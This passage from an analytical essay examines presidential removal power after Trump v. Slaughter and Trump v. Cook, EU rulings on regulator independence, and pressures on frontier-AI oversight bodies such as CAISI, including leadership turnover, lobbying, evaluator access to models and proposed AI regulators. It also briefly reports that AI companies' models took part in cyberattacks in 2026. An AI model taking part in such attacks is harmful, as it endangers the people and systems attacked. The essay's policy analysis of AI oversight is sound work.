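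Slaughter also argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* for ninety years. Roberts answered that a branch cannot gain a power simply by using it for a long time. Congress had passed nearly 300 provisions that let it veto executive decisions before the Court struck that practice down in 1983. Roberts also objected that Slaughter's position had no clear limit. If Congress could protect any official whenever this seemed reasonable, he wrote, it could take most of the Department of Justice out of the President's control.

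### The dissent's replies

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, mainly attacked step 3. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, which it leaves to Congress. The President needs the Senate's consent to appoint a commissioner, and the office exists only because Congress created it. Sotomayor saw no reason to infer an unlimited power to dismiss from a shared power to appoint. She also read the clause about faithful execution as a duty, which means that if a statute lists the grounds for dismissal, the President has to follow it.

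She argued that the majority had misread the debate of 1789. The House was deciding whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an official, and no version of the bill raised the question of whether Congress could limit his reasons for dismissal. She noted that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees with her, including some who broadly support the majority's view of the presidency. That makes her account more convincing, although Madison's own words favour Roberts.

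Early practice gives Sotomayor less support. In 1790 Congress put the national debt under a commission that included the Vice President and the Chief Justice, and the President could not remove either from his main job. Roberts replied that the President could still have removed them from the commission, and Sotomayor answered that no President ever did. Congress created nothing closely resembling the FTC until the ICC in 1887, so neither justice could cite a similar body from the founding period. How much that matters depends on whether Congress needs a precedent from the founders before it tries something new.

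Her third reply was that at-will dismissal lets a President cut short any fixed term and, in principle, fire members until only the chair is left. She named several bodies that the ruling probably exposes to such dismissals, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents.

Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this worry. Congress had given independent commissions power to write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought no President would control them. Now the President can direct them all. Gorsuch observed that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a rule from a second followed by a prosecution by a third.

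This danger differs from the one usually cited in the case for tenure, because here the firm is the victim. But it leads to the usual one, because a company with more to fear from the President also has more reason to seek his favour, and he can now offer more in return. *Slaughter* therefore strengthens premise 2, that firms press mainly through elected officials who can punish the regulator. For most federal commissions, it also removes the protection that premise 3 depends on.

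### Does dismissal make regulators accountable?

Someone could reject the majority's history and still think it reached the right result. Regulators make decisions that cost people money and sometimes destroy their livelihoods, and in a democracy somebody voters can remove should answer for those decisions. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, objects that the old rule produced officials "with no meaningful check on their power". This overstates the case, since courts could overturn the FTC's decisions and Congress controlled its budget, although neither check lets voters choose a different policy.

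The argument is strongest when a commission's members have come to favour the industry they regulate, as the ICC's did. For-cause protection then prevents a new President from replacing them, because favouring an industry is not malfeasance. Roosevelt faced a milder version of this problem with Humphrey. A President who campaigned on tougher regulation and won has a fair complaint if his predecessor's appointees can block it for years.

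This argument is weaker as an account of how voters control regulation in practice. As Besley and Coate argued about electricity, voters who judge a politician on everything at once will rarely punish him over one regulator. A presidential election covers far more issues than a governor's. A President in his second term cannot stand again, so voters can punish only his party.

At-will dismissal can also leave voters knowing who fired an official but not why. A President who must show cause has to state a reason, which journalists and courts can test. One who can dismiss an official without cause need not explain whether he objected to her general approach or to a case against a donor's company.

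If each President fully controls the commission, companies can also time a harmful merger. When one President would block it and the next would allow it, they can wait for the second, and no later President can easily separate them. Staggered, protected terms make that wait longer and less certain. Strict and lenient years may roughly balance out for routine inspections, but firms need only one lenient period for a decision that is hard to reverse.

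Making regulators accountable to a President has some value, especially as a remedy for a captured commission, but it does not reliably make them accountable to the public. It seems best suited to broad policy choices, such as how strict merger control should be. The case for it is much weaker when a regulator is deciding whether a particular company broke the law.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

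On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court blocked the president from firing Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Her term was due to run until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing her for cause, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The allegations came from the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The Court had struck down that office's protection from dismissal in *Collins*.

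A district court issued a preliminary injunction, which kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the injunction, and the Court refused by five votes to four. It therefore did not decide whether the allegations were true, or whether they would justify dismissal if they were. It decided that the government was unlikely to win on the arguments it had made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that:

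- judges can review whether the President had cause to remove a governor;
- a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though this may happen entirely in writing;
- judges can order that a governor stay in office during the lawsuit;
- the governors' for-cause protection is constitutional.

The Court did not fully define "cause", but it ruled out removing a governor just to get a more agreeable one. The government wanted "cause" to cover any concern about a governor's conduct or competence, while Cook wanted roughly the FTC's list. The majority chose a standard between the two, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job.

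The last holding attracted the most criticism. The government had not disputed that the protection was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in a dissent. The majority answered him because it did not want to leave the status of the central bank in doubt. It based the holding on history, regarding the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and which influenced the money supply without full presidential control. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026) reports Roberts's observation that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country gave up on an independent bank.

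The comparison with the early banks is loose. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the President could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. The Federal Reserve is a public body, and it also writes rules for commercial banks and supervises them. Those powers look much like the executive power in step 4 of *Slaughter*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court left open how much of this power the governors may use while they are protected from removal. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. Sotomayor had voted to protect Cook, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she called the majority's view of executive power a "half-baked theory" with undefined exceptions, the ABA Journal reports.

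The economists' argument about surprise inflation was a better reason than the Court's historical test for giving the Federal Reserve more protection than the FTC, but it supports only a difference in degree. If the danger of political interference justifies protecting people who set interest rates, it is at least some reason to protect people who inspect nuclear plants. The Court's test excludes those inspectors because no nuclear plants existed in 1791.

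### What Congress can still do

Congress probably cannot protect the members of commissions that use executive power from dismissal, but it can still shape how commissions work. The Congressional Research Service describes several options, all with drawbacks.

| Option | How it could limit a President | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | The Senate can reject nominees, or refuse to vote on them | Seats stay empty, and senators lose this control once they confirm somebody |
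| Quorum rule | A commission with too few members cannot act | Enforcement stops as well |
| Supermajority rule | A decision needs support from the other party | A minority can block action against a firm |
| Required procedure | The agency must follow set steps, which courts can enforce | Decisions take longer, and firms can afford more lawyers than the public can |
| Narrower powers | The President controls less | The regulator can also do less to firms |

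The details of a quorum or supermajority rule determine whom it helps. Suppose a commission has five seats, and the President fires the two members from the other party. If the law requires four votes for any decision, the three who remain can do nothing. That would deter a President who wants the commission to act, but suit one who wants it to leave an industry alone. Firms that want less regulation should therefore prefer the four-vote rule. If the law instead requires two-thirds of the members in office, two votes are enough, and the commission can still act after the firings. No version works equally well against both kinds of President.

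Powers are politically difficult to narrow because a President who does not want to lose them can veto the bill. If every member votes, Congress can pass a law with 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, but it needs 290 and 67 to override a veto. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect", because Congress can give power away more easily than it can take it back.

In *Slaughter*, the Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as they use no executive power. Congress could therefore probably protect from dismissal a group of experts who investigate an industry and publish what they find. But these experts could not make rules, impose penalties or sue, so like the early ICC's commissioners they would have secure jobs and little power. Publishing their findings might still help if the public acted on them, and it would make it harder for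 an enforcement agency to claim it had not known of a problem.

### Federal commissions since the ruling

Much of what the decision permits had already happened. By June 2026 Trump had dismissed dozens of officials protected by statute, and members of at least eight agencies had sued. On the day of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. The statutes still list grounds for dismissal, but a member the President fires from an agency like the FTC now has little prospect of getting the job back. Cook, by contrast, could stay in office while the lower courts considered the case against her.

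The President has also gained control by means other than dismissing commissioners. In 2025 he extended White House review of proposed rules to many independent agencies. In 2026 the government moved tens of thousands of additional staff positions, some of them at independent agencies, into a category with weaker job protection. The Court did not decide how far *Slaughter* applies to junior officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". If the ruling applies to staff, an investigator could lose her job over a case that her commissioners support.

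It is too early to know whether firms have benefited from the firings. In September 2025, six months after the firings, the FTC obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon, which counts against a simple prediction that firms will benefit. But the FTC had brought that case in 2023, under a different President, and cases that a commission never opens leave no public record.

### States and private bodies

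*Slaughter* interprets the part of the US Constitution that creates the presidency, so it does not apply to state regulators. State constitutions govern whether a governor can dismiss a utility commissioner, and many of them divide executive power among several elected officials, an arrangement the framers of the US Constitution rejected. A state can still give commissioners fixed terms and protect them from dismissal without cause, or let voters elect them.

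State regulators are at best a partial substitute. A state can enforce its own laws against a national company that does business there, but Congress can override those laws, so a company that dislikes them can lobby for a weaker federal rule that replaces every state's. State protection also lasts only as long as the state's legislature and courts uphold it.

The President has no say over who runs a private body such as an industry association or a certification company. These bodies can write standards, inspect their members and expel those that break the rules, but a firm that would rather not comply can usually leave. If Congress makes membership compulsory or lets the body punish firms, courts are more likely to treat it as part of the government and apply the rule in *Slaughter*. The board that inspects the auditors of US public companies is legally a private non-profit corporation,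 but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal.

### Where the law requires independence

European Union law, by contrast, requires member states to have independent regulators in some fields, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against a government that interferes with them.

The leading case is *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), which the Court decided in 2010. An EU directive required data-protection supervisors to act with "complete independence", but Germany's regional governments could oversee the supervisors that dealt with private companies. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from those companies. The Court disagreed, and held that the mere risk of political influence broke the rule, because supervisors might adjust their decisions in advance to please the government.

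The Court's explanation is close to premise 2. It observed that a regional government might itself want to use a company's data, or might favour companies important to the local economy. The judges did not need evidence that any government had done so.

Germany also argued, much as Roberts did, that officials who use public power should answer to ministers, who answer to parliament. The Court replied that democracy allows some public bodies to operate outside ministers' control if they obey the law and courts can review their decisions. Parliament could still appoint a supervisor's leaders and require reports from them. The Court's reasoning separates accountability for a regulator's general performance from control over its individual decisions, a distinction that is hard to maintain under *Slaughter*.

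In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), the Court ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data-protection commissioner's fixed term early. András Jóri's six-year term should have lasted until September 2014, but Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and did not let him finish his term or lead the new body. The Court held that a state may reorganise its supervisors but must let the person in office serve the full term unless there are serious, objectively verifiable reasons not to. Otherwise, a government could remove any supervisor by reorganising the office, and supervisors who knew this would be careful not to offend the government.

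In 2021, in a second *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), the Court applied similar reasoning to energy. German law let the federal government decide how the regulator should calculate charges for using electricity and gas networks. EU directives gave that task to the regulator alone, so Germany had broken them, even though its government had issued the rules openly and with legal authority. The Court held that the regulator had to be independent of the legislature as well as ministers.

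These cases partly answer McCallum's objection that a government can break its promise to leave a regulator alone as easily as any other promise. The German or Hungarian parliament cannot repeal an EU directive by itself. It would have to persuade other governments and the European Parliament, which is far harder than amending a national statute, so a company with influence over one government would usually need allies in several others.

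The protection is slow, though, and covers only fields where EU law demands it. Jóri won a ruling in principle more than two years after he lost his job and about five months before his term would have ended. By then the new authority had its own head, and forcing that person out would have threatened their independence too. In the United States, which now protects almost no other regulators, Cook kept her seat throughout because a judge could issue an injunction within weeks.

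## Pressures on the bodies that oversee frontier AI

An American president can now dismiss most federal commissioners at will, but the officials who oversee frontier AI were never protected from such dismissal. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies develop. None of the main bodies that oversee these companies in the United States, the European Union or Britain is an independent commission set up for the purpose.

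Secure tenure would help these bodies only if the first two premises of the case for it hold: their mandates conflict with what developers or users want, and developers put pressure on them mainly through politicians who can punish the bodies.

### Who can dismiss the overseers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency inside the Department of Commerce. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that CAISI scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI for dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The companies take part voluntarily. President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to, according to *Head of America's AI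 safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the government's science and technology department. No statute created it, so ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The head of the office is a Commission official, and the act sets no term for the post. The Commission takes no instructions from national governments, so the office has some independence from them, but not from the commissioners above it. Majone's worry that party politics was damaging the Commission's credibility therefore applies to its supervision of AI too.

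National authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and requires governments to give them adequate staff and money. It does not mention fixed terms or grounds for dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "complete independence" broadly when it ruled on data protection, but Article 70's wording is weaker, so judges may require less of governments under it.

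California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose director answers to the governor. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the governor appoints the department's head. In both states the attorney general can sue developers that break the law.

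| Body | Who chooses its head | Fixed term | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration | None | Test models that companies submit voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | The science and technology department | None in statute | Test models with the company's agreement |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | None in the AI Act | Investigate developers of general-purpose models and prepare fines |
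| National authorities in the EU | Each country decides | Each country decides | Enforce most of the AI Act's other rules |
| State attorneys general in California and New York | Voters | Four years | Sue developers that break state law |

The attorneys general are the most secure, because a governor who dislikes a lawsuit cannot dismiss them. But they have to win elections in which AI is one issue among many, so the bundling problem that Besley and Coate found in electricity regulation could affect them too.

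CAISI, the UK institute and the AI Office each sit inside a department that also promotes the industry they oversee, a weakness they share with Japan's old nuclear regulator. A senior official at the US Commerce Department who wants American AI companies to sell more abroad may not welcome a report from CAISI, which is in the same department, about the dangers of their products.

Premise 1 fits the AI Office and the states better than CAISI, at least as long as CAISI has no power to stop anything. An institute that only tests models, with the company's consent, has little conflict with the company. Its findings can help engineers fix a fault before release and can reassure customers. The conflict becomes serious when a body can delay a release, impose a fine or publish something embarrassing.

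### CAISI's directors

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company because it refused to loosen safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*.

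Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but one of its officials said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, an engineer, took over as acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its head two weeks earlier. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

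They had still not done so in early November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the administration had renamed the body again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the executive branch to use it.

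While CAISI lacked a permanent head, the White House took over more of its work. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* that CAISI was not listed as a participant. In October Reuters, in an article CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Reuters article also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the arrangement began around the time Burns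 left.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed, and since August members of Congress had been asking why.

Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Cybernews reported in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* that it answers to the president and his chief of staff, and Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that it has no statutory authority. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, joining a White House task force would have been awkward for the head of an independent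 commission.

### Political control and capture

One could see these events as the AI industry's capture of a safety agency, but Carpenter and Moss's strict definition would require evidence that the industry deliberately brought them about at the public's expense.

Burns's removal does not fit the pattern of a company capturing the body that oversees it. If Anthropic had captured CAISI, its former employee would have been an ideal director, yet the government reportedly forced him out because he had worked for the company. Anthropic's rivals might have wanted him gone, since CAISI tests their unreleased models too, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for his removal. The White House could also have been worried about an ordinary conflict of interest, but a rule against hiring people from the industry would have addressed that before he started and applied to every company.

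In October, Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026), so his next job does not suggest a reward from the industry either.

The administration was also willing to hurt Anthropic directly. In June it used export controls to make the company withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, three days after it became widely available. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* gives the officials' account. Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to a related model, Mythos, and about 50 more then received it, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials finally acted after Amazon told the government about a security flaw in Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying the company had not withheld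 any partner's name. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks.

These events show a government controlling both the evaluator and one of the companies it evaluates. They resemble what Justice Gorsuch feared when he wrote about companies that fall out of favour with the White House. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product for three weeks has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president. This supports premise 2, even though no company captured an oversight body.

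It is harder to tell whether industry pressure led to the end of publication. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, and a company could benefit from silence about its model's flaws. But OpenAI, one of the companies with most to lose from critical reports, had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The administration could also want secrecy for its own reasons, since it increasingly treats AI as a matter of national security. An email in which a company asked officials to suppress a report would be evidence of industry pressure, but none has come to light.

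Others argued that closer ties to the president could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is Huntington's old argument that an agency without political allies declines. CAISI's staff might gain influence inside the government this way, but outsiders could not check whether the White House acted on their findings.

A fixed term with for-cause protection would have made it harder to remove Burns, because having worked for a particular company is not neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House would then probably have checked his career more carefully before appointing him. His removal may make recruitment harder for a long time, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at one of a few companies, and any of those companies could come into conflict with the government.

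AI chips provide better evidence of an industry working through politicians. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also licenses exports of advanced AI chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. The decision came after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

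They also summarise a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The transfer could have been a way to quietly drop the case or a normal step towards prosecution, so it is much weaker evidence than the H200 decision, in which Nvidia wanted a restriction relaxed, went to the president and got most of what it wanted. But the president may have believed that sales to China were good for the country, and nobody needed to threaten a regulator to get the change.

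### Studies of capture in AI policy

Researchers have studied capture in AI policy mainly through interviews and press reports. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 study and sorted what they heard into channels of influence:

- Fifteen of the 17 interviews brought up agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others.
- Thirteen brought up advocacy, such as lobbying.
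- Ten brought up academic capture, in which companies influence research, for example by funding it.
- Nine brought up information management, in which companies control what policymakers get to know.

In seven interviews, experts mentioned the status that makes officials defer to people from AI companies, and in seven they mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. Their concern is therefore closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers to entry that Stigler emphasised.

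The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, but they don't measure how much influence it had. Experts may mention lobbying often because companies have to disclose it, while an official's admiration for a famous engineer leaves no record. The sample was also small, at seventeen people, and they spoke before Trump's second term, during which the White House changed its policy and CAISI got its current name.

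Abeba Birhane and colleagues relied on press coverage instead. Their May 2026 study lists 27 mechanisms of capture and applies them to 100 news articles. The list is useful to anyone designing a regulator because it includes methods that a rule about lobbying or later employment would miss. But the articles show only which mechanisms journalists write about. Reporters have more reason to cover a company that gets its way than one that officials ignore, so frequent mentions of a mechanism do not show that it usually works.

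Both studies are therefore more useful for understanding how capture might happen in AI than for judging whether it has. Neither tracks a particular rule from draft to final text and compares the changes with what each company asked for. Research that did this would come much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, and it could draw partly on public consultations and lobbying disclosures.

### Lobbying and election spending

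OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. These sums are modest for a large company, but far more money has been committed to elections. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favours light regulation of AI. Its backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million, over ten times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

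The spending supports premise 2, since donors who wanted to influence officials directly would have little reason to finance congressional campaigns. It also shows that the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Stigler's theory treats an industry as a single buyer of regulation, but Anthropic was funding support for candidates whom another developer's president was spending money to defeat. Leading the Future still had at least five times the amount Anthropic gave.

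Companies adjust quickly when power changes hands. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia then looked for Democratic lobbyists before Huang was due to testify to House and Senate panels. A company would not do this if it could get what it wanted from officials regardless of who was in Congress.

### Expertise and access to models

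Governments also struggle to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model. In 2025 the maximum salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200. OpenAI's stock awards, which came on top of salaries, averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that average, an engineer who spent two years at CAISI instead of OpenAI might give up about $3 million in stock. Much of that value depends on OpenAI's future share price, and not every OpenAI employee could do CAISI's work, but the pay gap is still far wider than the one between patent examiners and patent attorneys.

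CAISI's budget is $10 million. The Associated Press reports that this is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would put the British figure at around $80 million. If each CAISI researcher costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people. They would have to keep up with at least five large companies that each release new models several times a year.

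The most unusual pressure comes from the companies' control over their models. A bank examiner can demand to see the loan book, but CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Private evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the use of independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that their companies can limit these firms' access and stop using them.

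An evaluator that has found a serious flaw therefore faces a choice like the commissioner's earlier decision about whether to bring a case. Let B be the public benefit of publishing a critical report, q the amount by which publication raises the chance that the company withdraws access, and A the benefit of continued access. An evaluator that cares only about the public should publish if:

B > q × A

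Suppose an agency is deciding whether to publish a report on a company's model. Continued access would let it test eight more of the company's models, and publishing raises the chance of losing that access by 25 percentage points. Publishing would therefore lose it two tests on average, so it should publish only if the report does more good than those tests would. Protecting officials from being fired without cause doesn't change this, because the company is threatening the agency's work rather than anyone's job. A legal duty to hand over models would reduce the added risk of losing access to nearly zero.

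CAISI's record is at least consistent with this. NDTV reports that CAISI published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download and test these open-weight models, so CAISI did not need the developers' permission. An administration that sees China as its main rival would also be happy to publicise the faults of Chinese models, and this may be the better explanation.

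The evidence on premise 2 is therefore mixed. Companies go to politicians when they want a law blocked or an export rule changed, but they can rely on an evaluator's need for access to get a more favorable evaluation, possibly without asking for one.

### Users and voters

AI companies could plausibly have a good deal of platform power, Culpepper and Thelen's term for the political protection that companies get from satisfied users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. Some users had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator that ordered a popular model off the market might face the same anger, and the developer could encourage it through the chatbot, as Uber did through its app.

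The June restrictions on Anthropic came close to testing this, but Fable 5 had been widely available for only three days, too short a time for many people to come to depend on it. Users can also switch to another company's model fairly easily, so they would probably care more about a rule that affected every chatbot than about action against one company.

The November 2026 elections suggest that voters like the AI industry much less than they like its products. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the network's exit poll, in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Most thought AI does more harm than good, and large majorities opposed a data centre being built in their community. Most self-identified Republicans opposed one too, although they voted mainly for Republican candidates. Lau and colleagues report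 that an NBC exit poll similarly found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters.

These results count against the claim that consumers want the mandate relaxed. But people can object to a nearby data centre over its electricity and water use without having any view on how the government should test AI models. Neither result measures how many voters would accept a slower or more expensive chatbot in return for stricter testing. CBS News also notes that data centres were not voters' most important issue.

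Data centres also meet all the conditions under which consumers tend to support a mandate. Neighbours can see the harm, expect to suffer it themselves and vote where the decision is made. An AI flaw that might help somebody build a weapon meets these conditions much less well. A few companies bear the cost of preventing it now, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone and may never become visible. Wilson would have expected a mandate to prevent such flaws to depend on campaigners and scandals. There were several scandals in 2026, when AI companies' models took part in cyberattacks.

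The new Congress may keep paying attention to the issue for a while. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Some of these chairs were already lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. If Bernstein was right that public anger fades, CAISI or any successor will most need secure support in the years after these hearings end.

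### When developers ask for regulation

Several developers have asked for more oversight, contrary to the assumption in Premise 1 that they would rather have less. Besides OpenAI's request for more support for CAISI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI.

On a generous reading, developers who call for regulation mean it. Their engineers see the dangers before anyone else does. A company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may lose customers to one that does not, so a company that wants to be careful has reason to prefer a rule that binds everybody. Developers also suffer if a competitor's accident turns the public against all of them. On this reading, the regulator holds companies to precautions that they would jointly choose but that each is tempted to skip.

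When large developers ask for regulation, they may want rules that suit them. If testing cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. Companies can also ask for a weak national rule to block stronger state laws, or for a regulator that depends on them for staff and information. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting as a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. He was talking about proposals to restrict Chinese models, though, and a company could support those for commercial reasons while sincerely wanting safety tests.

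It is better to judge a proposal by its details than by the motives of the people making it. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is a poor way to keep out small competitors. A developer's request for regulation is more convincing if it includes compulsory testing, publication of the results and penalties that would hurt the developer itself, and less convincing if the developer can choose its own examiner.

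The voluntary accord that leading developers signed with Trump in September 2026 has some of this weakness. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee, which will judge whether they are keeping to the accord, to first meet by 31 January 2027. Scott Kupor, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and enforce the rules. Those officials would need expert staff and access to the models, but the body meant to have both had no permanent director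 that autumn.

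## Proposed frontier AI regulators and their safeguards

Between June and November 2026, a legal scholar, two chief executives and several members of Congress proposed new bodies to oversee frontier AI. Most would have powers that CAISI lacks, including the power to stop a model's release. But *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the President dismiss the head of any federal agency that can punish companies. The proposals therefore depend on other safeguards, such as secure funding, guaranteed access to models and limits on where staff may work after they leave.

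### A public commission

Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, proposed the regulator most like the FTC. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) calls for five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate developers, demand regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein left open whether it should license developers and whether developers should fund the commission.

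Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent, but doubts that Congress still has the authority to do so. He suggests that the President could instead publicly agree to respect for-cause protection. No court would enforce this promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

The earlier example of a commissioner with a case against a powerful firm shows how a public promise might work. Bringing the case was worth $100,000 to her and the rest of her term was worth $500,000, so she would bring it if the chance of dismissal was below 20%. Without protection, the chance was 25%. If a public promise made the President more hesitant to dismiss her and the chance fell to 15%, she would bring the case.

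But a President is most likely to break his promise in a case that matters a great deal to him, or to a company he wants to help, and those are the cases in which a commissioner needs it. The promise also binds only the President who made it. A commissioner who began a seven-year term in mid-2027 would serve more than five of those years under later Presidents.

Sunstein does not propose a term length or any limits on later employment. Congress can still legislate on both, and a commission whose members the President can dismiss needs such rules more than the old FTC did.

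### An agency on the aviation model

According to TechCentral, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. The FAA has a single head who serves a five-year term, but the law lists no grounds for dismissal. The director of Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had the same arrangement when the company's allies tried to get him removed.

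An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. If an AI agency worked this way, a model would stay off the market until the agency approved it, whereas under most of the other proposals a model can be released unless the regulator intervenes. A government can leave an agency's posts empty without dismissing anyone, and these vacancies would help developers if the agency had to order a halt but hurt them if it had to give approval.

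Compulsory approval would also give developers a stronger reason to press the regulator for quick and favourable decisions. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, each month of review would cost its developer $1 billion. The White House has shown little interest in an agency with this power. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

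### A standards body modelled on FINRA

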